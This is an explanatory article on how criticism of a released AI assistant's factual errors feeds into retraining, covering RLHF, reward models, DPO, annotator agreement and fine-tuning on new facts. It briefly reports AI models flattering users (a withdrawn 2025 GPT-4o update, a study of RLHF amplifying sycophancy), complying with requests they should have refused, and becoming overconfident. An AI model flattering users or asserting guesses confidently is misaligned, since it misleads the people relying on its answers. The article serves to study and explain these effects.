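# How human criticism of a released AI model's errors changes its measured accuracy over time

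## How a released assistant is corrected and retrained

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Each is built on a large language model, a system that produces text piece by piece. Assistants get facts wrong, and users notice some of the mistakes and object. Developers collect these objections, along with judgements from paid reviewers, and train later releases on them. OpenAI has gathered public feedback on ChatGPT since releasing it in 2022, and competitors' products also have feedback buttons.

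An assistant that many people correct may not become steadily more accurate, because the disputed fact can be lost at several points between an objection and the next release.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At the start of training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. Training then adjusts the weights over millions of sentences, and the model becomes more likely to choose words like "right", "around" or "back". This stage is called pretraining and takes months, according to OpenAI. The finished weights hold patterns rather than copies of the sentences, so an engineer can't correct the date of a battle by looking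 up an entry and changing it. A sentence usually has several plausible continuations, and the program picks among them partly by chance, so the same question can get the right date on one occasion and a wrong date on another.

A pretrained model is not yet a good assistant. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the training methods used after pretraining, describes an "objective mismatch" between pretraining, which teaches the model the statistics of text, and the user's goal, such as getting a question answered. It lists incorrect facts among the results of this mismatch.

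Developers therefore add post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two main stages of this process for ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt (the user's text), reward signals score them, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

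Some of those scores are based on human judgement. People cannot score every answer that a model writes during training, so developers use a sample of human judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which can then score any answer. Training an assistant to produce answers that a reward model scores highly is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can use other signals as well. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its own written rules and whether users like the answers, among other things, and calls the choice of signals a difficult question. The developer decides how much correctness counts against the other goals.

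### What an objection in a conversation changes

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and the assistant answers 1867. The user correctly replies, "No, it was 1869", and the assistant apologises and gives the right year. This correction doesn't change the model's weights. It only becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. Someone else who asks the same question a minute later has the same chance of being told 1867.

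OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can keep saved details and a running summary about a user, which it uses when answering that person. The user can correct or delete these notes, which are stored outside the model's weights and apply only to that user's account. However, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to train its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on.

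Written notes stored outside a model's weights can improve its performance. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models a store of written rules and tested them on 97 simulated customer-service tasks from a bank, each presented four times. After a failure, the model received the verified sequence of actions and used it to write a rule for the store. The success rate of one model, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 0.248 without the store to 0.397 with it, with no change to its weights. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The test was also easier than ordinary use because the corrections were free of error and the model met the same tasks again.

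Tablan and colleagues give three reasons not to change a released model's weights for every correction: training is costly, it can destroy old skills, and each update requires new evaluation and safety checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) emphasizes the checks. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests that apply to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in use once those weights change.

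Developers release a model in versions, each with weights that stay fixed until the next update. Product names don't reliably identify versions. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding tool Codex kept the GPT-5.6 Sol from July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the August release, distinguishes the two by month.

### One wrong date on its way to the next version

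The user who typed the right year into the chat made a correction that a developer can easily miss. A thumbs-down is easier to find. When a user rates a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI's terms are similar. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the entire conversation may be used for training after a user rates a response, even if that user has opted out of training. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts. If an editor at a publishing house catches "1867" in such an account, OpenAI won't train on the correction unless the employer has chosen to share data.

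The developer then filters the feedback. OpenAI lists filters for data quality, personal information and harmful content, but does not say whether anyone checks an objection against the facts. A thumbs-down alone does not show what the user disliked, which could be the year, the tone or the length. The record is more useful if the user adds a critique, which states what is wrong ("wrong year"), or a correction, which is a repaired version of the answer. A developer can also collect a comparison by showing a person two answers, one with 1867 and one with 1869, and recording which one the person judges better.

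The developer can use the record in training by adding a repaired answer to the fine-tuning examples, or by feeding the judgement to the reward model so that answers like the faulty one score lower. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report in *Constraining Participation* that OpenAI used the second method for GPT-4, its main model of 2023. It trained reward models on answers that ChatGPT users had marked as not factual, along with further labelled comparisons, and these made GPT-4 less likely to make things up than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

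The canal conversation is one of a very large number of training examples, and retraining shifts the probabilities of many answers at once rather than replacing one year with another. The next version may correctly give 1869, or it may abstain by answering that it does not know. It may also get the canal right but start to misdate something else, or keep answering 1867 because the examples included too little about canals to change the answer.

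Developers test an updated model before releasing it. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it used fixed sets of test questions, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests and finally an A/B test, in which it gives the updated model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the model. At that time, OpenAI measured hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) mostly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch. It promised to change this after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter users.

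A complaint like the one in the canal conversation can be used to train a model or to test it. OpenAI keeps a set of conversations in which users reported factual errors by earlier versions. It runs new versions on this set, and another model with web access grades the answers. OpenAI says the data that business customers choose to share will help it both measure model quality and inform training. If the same conversation were used for both, a correct answer on the test would show little about the model's accuracy on dates that nobody had flagged.

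When the new version is released, users ask it questions, some object to its answers, and another round begins. A round is one cycle of collecting feedback on the current version and training the next one on it. GPT-4o went through five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, but rounds can be far shorter. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, releases a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same steps there. Software turns users' reactions into rewards, training adjusts the model's weights, and the company releases the result if a set of tests shows no serious decline. The paper reports that the measure of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, and they measure users'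 reactions, which are an imperfect guide to accuracy because an edit can stay in the code when nobody has found its bug.

### Who objects, and what they are able to check

Below, a critic is any person who judges a model's answers, and a critic model is a model that does the same. Critics differ considerably in what they can verify.

Trainers are people whom developers pay to write, rate or correct answers. They follow written guidelines and, unlike most users, judge answers even when nothing looks wrong. Chaudhari and colleagues estimate that thousands to millions of judgements are needed, so developers use many trainers in parallel and have to train them to agree on the criteria. Agreement makes the data consistent but not necessarily true. If the guidelines stress clarity and the schedule leaves no time to look anything up, a whole team can agree on a clear paragraph that wrongly dates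 the canal to 1867. Any of them could check that date online in a few minutes, but a drug interaction or a point of tax law would be harder to check.

Developers need subject experts, such as doctors, lawyers or historians, who can catch errors that read well and that a quick search would not expose. These experts are few and their time is expensive, and outside their own field they check things about as well as any other careful reader. The "internal experts" who try out OpenAI's candidate models before a launch are a different group, whose expertise is in how a model ought to behave.

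Users are by far the largest group of people who can correct a released assistant, and they know things no trainer can, such as whether the code ran on their machine or the restaurant was open. But people mostly ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they often can't recognise a wrong one. A pupil who asks what year a canal opened for an essay, and is wrongly told 1867, has no reason to object and may even thank the assistant.

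*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how much harm such thanks can do. Unlike assistants with fixed versions, its small language models retrained every night on those of the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In one series, a simulated customer asked for a task and saw only the conversation, not the database where the task was supposed to be carried out. A separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The models were tiny by current standards and the customers were software, so the figure will not carry over to ChatGPT, but Kongsilp's explanation probably will: "a reaction carries no information the user did not have".

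### Preferred, believed and correct

Human feedback comes in different kinds, and treating them as one harms an assistant's accuracy. Suppose a critic compares two answers about when the Suez Canal opened. One is a single line with the correct year, 1869. The other gives 1867, in three well-written paragraphs about the digging, the ships and the opening ceremony. The critic doesn't know the year and picks the longer answer. That choice is a preference, not a judgment about the date. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) traced the model's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

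Another critic marks 1869 as an error because he remembers 1859 from school. He sincerely believes his correction, but 1859 is the year digging began on the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869.

People tend to prefer answers they believe, and much of what they believe is true, which is why feedback works as well as it does. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. When preference, belief and truth differ, training moves the model toward whatever the critics recorded. The usual theory of RLHF assumes that a true reward function lies behind people's judgements, but Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a developer never has access to it. The developer can verify that a new version scores higher on an estimate learned from feedback, but this may mean little where the estimate is wrong. Even a perfect estimate would not guarantee accuracy, because the true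 function in that theory represents what people want from an answer, and people can sincerely want a false one, such as that the canal opened in 1859.

This leaves two questions about any assistant that learns from its critics. The first is whether its share of correct answers rises over successive rounds. The second is whether anyone would know, since the people and models that grade a new version may be wrong about the same things as the critics who helped train it.

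## What trainers and users record when they criticise an answer

A critic may pass on everything they know about an error or almost none of it, depending on how the developer collects feedback. Suppose a user asks how long the Suez Canal took to build, and the assistant answers in three steps: work began in 1859, the canal opened in 1867, so construction took eight years. The second step is wrong. The canal opened in 1869, so the correct answer is ten years. A critic who knows the correct date would leave the following records.

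| Form of feedback | Record for the canal answer | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | One negative mark on the whole answer | Whether the problem is factual, where it is, and the right year |
| Comparison | Another answer is better | Whether either answer is correct |
| Marked error span | A highlight on "1867" | Why the year is wrong, and the right year |
| Marked wrong step | A mark on step 2 | Which part of the step is wrong, and the right year |
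| Correction | A repaired answer with 1869 and ten years | Why the critic changed it |
| Written critique | "The canal opened in 1869, not 1867, so it took ten years" | Little in this case, but many critiques are vaguer |
| Next message | "That's wrong, it was 1869" | Which of the two dates the user means |

A thumbs-down counts against the correct starting date and subtraction as well as the wrong year, 1867. A user who gives a thumbs-up for the clear layout also endorses the wrong year. Marking the faulty step is more precise, and it can help even when the critic doesn't supply the right answer. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated users who responded to 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". A small model revised the solutions in response, and training on the revisions raised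 its average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Comparisons also lose information about how strongly people prefer one reply to another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers, recruited through online job platforms, choose the more helpful and honest of two replies and let them record how strongly they preferred it. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, so a moderate liking for a friendlier tone counted as much as a firm objection to a false date. A comparison would also produce a winner if both replies gave false dates.

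A developer can compare a correction with the original answer to find the error, but this works poorly if the critic also improved the style. None of the seven records in the table shows whether the critic looked anything up.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much each added detail in feedback helps a model correct an answer. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers, for instance by swapping a name or number for a related but wrong one, and then asked Gemini and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to improve the answers. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86%, 90%, 93% and 96% under the same four conditions. The models' weights did not change during these revisions,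 and the feedback was more reliable than a user's because the model that planted each error also wrote the complaint about it.

### How often critics agree

People who criticise answers often disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which trainers and researchers picked the same answer out of four only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task (chance would give 25%). A later project got more agreement by giving trainers detailed instructions and staying in close contact with them. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), when that project's trainers chose between two summaries (chance would give 50%), they agreed with researchers 77% of the time and with one another 72% of the time.

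The researchers who wrote the instructions agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed mistakes or only settled which conventions to follow.

Published agreement rates also depend on whom the developer hires. Trainers for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. But *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that OpenAI tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Such a test could exclude a historian who was right about a date when the researchers were wrong. Bai and colleagues instead selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing. These workers agreed with the researchers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, though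 Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unrepresentative.

Many disagreements are about whether the difference between two answers matters rather than which answer is better. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which an expert group and members of the public judged 209 pairs of answers and could call a pair equal. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred one answer and the other called the pair equal.

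Agreement between annotators looks lower after correcting for chance. Cohen's kappa makes this correction, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports values of 0.27 and 0.39 for two datasets of human preferences, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

None of these rates measures accuracy. If every pair had a right choice and two equally good critics made independent mistakes, 73% agreement would mean each was right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). If the critics shared misconceptions, the same agreement rate would mean they were right less often.

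### Errors that critics miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether critics notice factual errors and whether a confident tone makes them harder to notice. They had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers were told to mark the errors and check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

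When the models had no instruction about tone, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers found them in 20.3%. For cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. Of these three styles, assertive answers had the fewest errors by the crowdworkers' count, at 2.2%, but the most by the researchers', at 24.6%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were about 60 answers for each style and the researchers knew what they were testing.

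Overall impressions also affected the crowdworkers' judgement of facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a question with the answer to a different one. This made the answer irrelevant but no less factual, yet the crowdworkers reported more factual errors. A separate group gave each answer an overall score, and factual errors lowered this score much less than refusals to answer did. A developer who collects only an overall score may therefore learn little about accuracy.

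Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken links, which they could have caught with a single click.

The models in both studies are several generations old. Newer models make fewer crude mistakes, but their answers may be no easier to check. In 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, check the revised answers in their experiment. The annotators couldn't rule out that the revisions had introduced new errors. The researchers also tried having people compare whole answers side by side, but found this too difficult to do at scale because the answers were long and covered many fields.

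### What developers can find in ordinary conversations

Many users react to an assistant's answer in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, studied these reactions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. About two-thirds of the conversations ended after one answer and so contained no reaction. The researchers read 223 of the longer ones and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Users rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times and praised the answer nine times. They told the model it was wrong only 31 times, and 18 of those messages included a correction. Some of the corrections, such as "No, I wanted...", clarified what the user wanted rather than correcting a fact.

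How much feedback researchers find depends on how they define it. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. It classed 26.5% of all user messages as new attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations and counted feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, though another reader might call this a new task. Their annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback.

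Finding feedback in large collections requires software, which makes many mistakes. The program from the 2024 study reported 134 pieces of feedback in the conversations the researchers had read, but only 58 matched the 101 they had found. It never identified a message as a plain "that's incorrect" without a correction. It produced 173,859 examples from the whole collection, of which only about 75,000 were genuine if the same error rate held.

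Much of the genuine feedback applies only to the person who gave it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference rather than correcting an error. In the 2026 study, a model classified just 48% of complaints from real conversations as ones that should affect answers to other users, and a human checker accepted 86% of its classifications.

Training on mined feedback has brought modest gains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a model on answers that users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the untrained model 78% of the time. But GPT-4 also preferred the answers of a model trained on randomly chosen chats 75% of the time, so the praise itself added little. Praise can also be harmful. Liu and colleagues found that some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused.

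Researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes only the original question, and trained smaller models on the rewritten answers, with mixed results. With WildChat data, showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised one smaller model's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but lowered its score on a test of longer, harder requests from 27.97 to 23.38.

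Flawed grading may explain some of these disappointing results. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models the complaints from real conversations, the larger model fixed 89% of problems, up from 70%, and the smaller one fixed 53%, up from 26%. Yet in cases where only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, a critic model preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. But the same critic model had also judged which problems were fixed, and in real conversations those judgments matched a human annotator's only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.24). The critic model may therefore have chosen the better revision more often than these figures imply.

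Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026) trained four models directly on users' follow-up messages from 14,000 conversations, without sorting the messages into praise and complaints. The models mostly improved slightly at following instructions. Their scores on MMLU-Pro, which is a better guide to accuracy because it tests knowledge and reasoning, changed by between -0.1 and +0.8 percentage points.

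### Which errors users flag

Users can only report errors they notice, and they don't report all of those. The 2024 study compared its findings with an earlier analysis of 100 chatbot conversations from 2019. Those conversations contained 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback, so even if each piece concerned a different error, more than three-quarters of the errors drew no objection. Users of newer models give feedback more than twice as often, but they don't necessarily notice a larger share of the errors.

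Missed errors matter more when users overlook some kinds more often than others. Suppose users flag obvious errors, such as naming the wrong canal, ten times as often as subtle ones, such as a date that is two years off. The invented figures below describe a version that gives 100,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and allow for a few users who object to correct answers.

| Type of answer | Number | Chance of a flag | Flags | Share of all flags |
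|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious error | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 54% |
| Subtle error | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 22% |
| Correct | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | 24% |

Subtle errors make up 80% of the mistakes but receive only 22% of the flags, and mistaken objections to correct answers account for a larger share. Of the unflagged answers, 9.8% are wrong, which is hardly better than the average for all answers. A developer who treated unflagged answers as correct would train the next version on nearly all of the current version's errors.

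A developer could make up for the subtle errors users miss by counting each flag on a subtle error ten times, but would have to know how many they had missed. The developer would also find it hard to tell those flags from mistaken objections without checking the facts. Paid trainers also judge answers that users didn't flag, but they too miss errors in confident prose.

The same bias distorts what developers see after an update. If the next version fixed every obvious error and nothing else, its error rate would fall by a fifth, from 10% to 8%. Flags would fall by more than half, from 370 to 172, and 92 of the remaining flags would be objections to correct answers.

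## Learning from ratings and comparisons

Training on ratings and comparisons can make a correct answer much more frequent if the model already gives it sometimes, but it helps little with facts the model never gets right.

### From choices to scores

Developers build most reward models from comparisons. As Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow*, people find it easier to choose between two answers than to give one answer an accurate absolute rating. To turn these choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score, r, and that only the gap between two scores determines how often critics prefer answer A to answer B:

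chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, critics choose each one half the time. They choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a question would not change these percentages, so no particular score separates true answers from false ones. Two answers that both misdate the Suez Canal can still have very different scores.

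To build the reward model, Dong and colleagues took an assistant that had already gone through fine-tuning and replaced its last layer, which normally produces text, with one that produces a single number. They then trained it on comparisons to reduce this loss:

loss = −log(chance that the formula gave to the critic's actual choice)

Suppose a critic prefers an answer that gives the date 1869 to one that gives 1867. If the reward model scores the 1869 answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and training changes the weights more. When 73% of critics choose 1869, the average loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores is 1 point in favour of 1869. The gap therefore measures how popular an answer is with the critics, which matches its accuracy only as far as they can recognise the right date.

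A developer can use the same curve for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by fitting each answer's score to its chance of a thumbs-up. A score of zero then means that the answer is equally likely to get either rating, not that it is on the border between true and false.

Reward models also mispredict which answer critics would choose. Dong and colleagues built one from a small Llama 3 model and tested it on pairs of answers where the better one was known. It picked the better answer in 99.4% of easy chat pairs but only 65.1% of hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A variant that read both answers together did better on reasoning questions (94.7% against 86.4%) but hardly better on hard chat pairs (65.8%). Newer reward models may do better, but the gap between easy and hard pairs matters for accuracy because a subtle factual error can make a pair hard.

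### Training the assistant on the scores

In RLHF, the developer trains the assistant to earn a high average score without moving too far from the model it started as. For each prompt, training tries to maximise:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its starting probability. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. The optimisation pressure, β, sets how far training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, and a larger β weakens the penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β this way. Many other papers multiply the penalty by β instead, so their β is the inverse of this one.

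According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty is meant to keep the assistant near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the assistant from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

This objective has an exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. For any model, the objective equals (1/β) × log Z minus (1/β) times the model's KL divergence from this solution. The first term doesn't depend on the model, and a KL divergence can't be negative, so the best model is the one with zero divergence from the solution.

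Nobody can calculate Z directly, because that would require scoring every possible text. Developers instead approach the solution in small steps, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Shapira and colleagues treat the formula as the ideal result that such algorithms approximate.

The penalty still allows large changes. Dong and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's 2022 project, the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability averaged more than exp(25), or about 70 billion. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word pieces, so in an answer with 200 of them, raising each one's probability by 13% would be enough to produce a ratio of about that size.

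### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model by rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

reward = (1/β) × log(new probability / starting probability) + (1/β) × log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from another's. The difference involves only probabilities that a developer can calculate. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts this difference into the same loss and trains the assistant on the comparisons directly. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes for pairs that the assistant currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the assistant could degenerate.

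With perfect optimisation, DPO and RLHF would produce the same assistant from the same comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable in training. However, developers often apply it to a fixed set of comparisons, sometimes between other models' answers. Dong and colleagues warn that the assistant can then move towards answers that the set doesn't cover, which is one reason to collect new comparisons in repeated rounds. DPO also doesn't make the comparisons more accurate, so if critics prefer the answer 1867, it makes that answer more likely, as RLHF would.

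### A date that the model gets right 40% of the time

Suppose an assistant gives the correct opening date of the Suez Canal 40% of the time and a wrong date 60% of the time, and correct answers score 1 point higher. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the weight of the correct answers by exp(1), or about 2.72, and leaves the weight of the wrong answers unchanged. The new share of correct answers is 0.4 × 2.72 / (0.4 × 2.72 + 0.6), or 64%. At β = 2, the multiplier is about 7.39 and the share is 83%. The table applies the same calculation to other starting points.

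| Correct at the start | Correct at β = 1 | Correct at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% |
| 40% | 64% | 83% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

Accuracy improves most on facts that the model already gets right some of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the scores, where p is the starting share of correct answers. The p(1 − p) term is largest when p is a half and zero when the model is always right or always wrong.

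A language model rarely gives any date a probability of exactly zero. But if the correct date starts at one in a million, β = 2 raises that probability only to about seven in a million. The model would almost never produce the date during trial-and-error training, so the reward model would almost never score it.

This limits how much accuracy can rise. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 90% chance of answering correctly on 30 questions, 40% on another 40 and zero on the remaining 30 has an expected accuracy of 43%. If correct answers always score 1 point higher than incorrect ones, expected accuracy rises to 55% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 2, but no value of β can take it above 70%, because the last 30 questions stay at zero.

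Critics can also make the model less accurate. If they prefer the wrong date and the correct one scores 1 point lower, the correct date's share falls from 40% to 20% at β = 1 and to 8% at β = 2.

Developers can use a reward model without changing any weights by having the assistant write several answers and showing the user only the highest-scoring one. If each answer has a 40% chance of giving the correct date and the reward model always ranks the correct date first, writing four answers raises the chance of showing it to 87%. But if none of the answers contains the correct date, the reward model can't supply it.

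### Half-known facts, common falsehoods and abstention

The calculation suggests that most accuracy gains from ratings and comparisons come from getting the model to use knowledge it already has. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to describe the misconception, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. The model learns both the misconception and its correction from its pretraining text. Comparisons can then train it to give the correction without teaching it new facts.

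Feedback can also reduce errors by encouraging abstention. Suppose the model gives a wrong date 90% of the time and abstains the other 10%. If abstentions score 2 points higher than wrong dates, then at β = 1 the share of wrong answers falls from 90% to 55%. A test that counts only correct answers would show no improvement, because the model still gives none.

Critics may not reward a model for abstaining, though. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores that fell more for refusals than for factual errors, and training on scores like these would teach the model to guess.

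### GPT-4 before and after human feedback

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after RLHF. Although GPT-4 is now several generations old, the comparison is useful because both versions share the same pretraining. The report's chart of successive ChatGPT versions can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of RLHF.

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to a model before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, a difference of only four questions on a 30-question test. On the largest set, 1,080 medical questions, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. These results give no sign that feedback added much knowledge. But multiple-choice questions list the right answer, so they may miss improvements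 in the model's ability to produce it without seeing it. OpenAI didn't compare written answers because the trained model was better at following instructions, which could have skewed the comparison.

The results were different on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can pick true answers over tempting false ones such as common sayings. Before RLHF, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but afterwards it did much better. For instance, it no longer chose the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. It still failed a question about a guitarist named Elvis who was an actor's son, choosing Presley instead of Perkins.

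We would expect this large gain on common falsehoods, with no gain on exams, if feedback mainly changes which of its known answers a model gives. But OpenAI didn't check whether the RLHF data included questions from TruthfulQA, so some of the gain may come from training on the test questions.

RLHF also made GPT-4's calibration worse. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The probabilities matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less well afterwards.

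The formula offers one possible explanation. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 40% on each of ten questions, and that answer is right on four of them, so the model is well calibrated. If the reward model scores every top answer 1 point higher than the alternatives because it sounds plausible, whether or not it is right, the probability rises to 64% on all ten questions. The model is then overconfident, because its top answer is still right on only four.

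### Whether fine-tuning can teach new facts

Ratings and comparisons can only favour answers that already exist. Supervised fine-tuning seems to avoid this limit, because a trainer can write the missing fact and have the model imitate it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's pretrained PaLM 2-S model and short questions about people, places and works.

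The researchers first measured what the model knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, each time taking the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts outside the training set.

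The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If the researchers stopped training then, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and training on them did little harm. After 50 passes it had memorised all of them, and its accuracy on other facts had fallen. When every training example was unknown, accuracy on test facts that the model had reliably known before fine-tuning was 95.6% at the early stopping point but 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that did not appear in training.

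The most useful training examples were facts that the model got right with some prompts and wrong with others. Training on these gave 43.6% accuracy overall, compared with 40.5% for training on facts it always got right. Most of the difference came from other facts that the model sometimes got right, on which accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. This fits the 40% example, although the experiment used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF.

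Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, the original model answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stopping point. The model trained to abstain answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers from 57% to 22%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

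The study covered one model and short answers, but later work supports the main finding. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites studies that found the same effect in long texts and in individual claims within instruction data. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that names learned in fine-tuning become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so a model may answer the wrong question with a newly learned name. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the errors to forgetting, because learning new facts damages the model's record of old ones.

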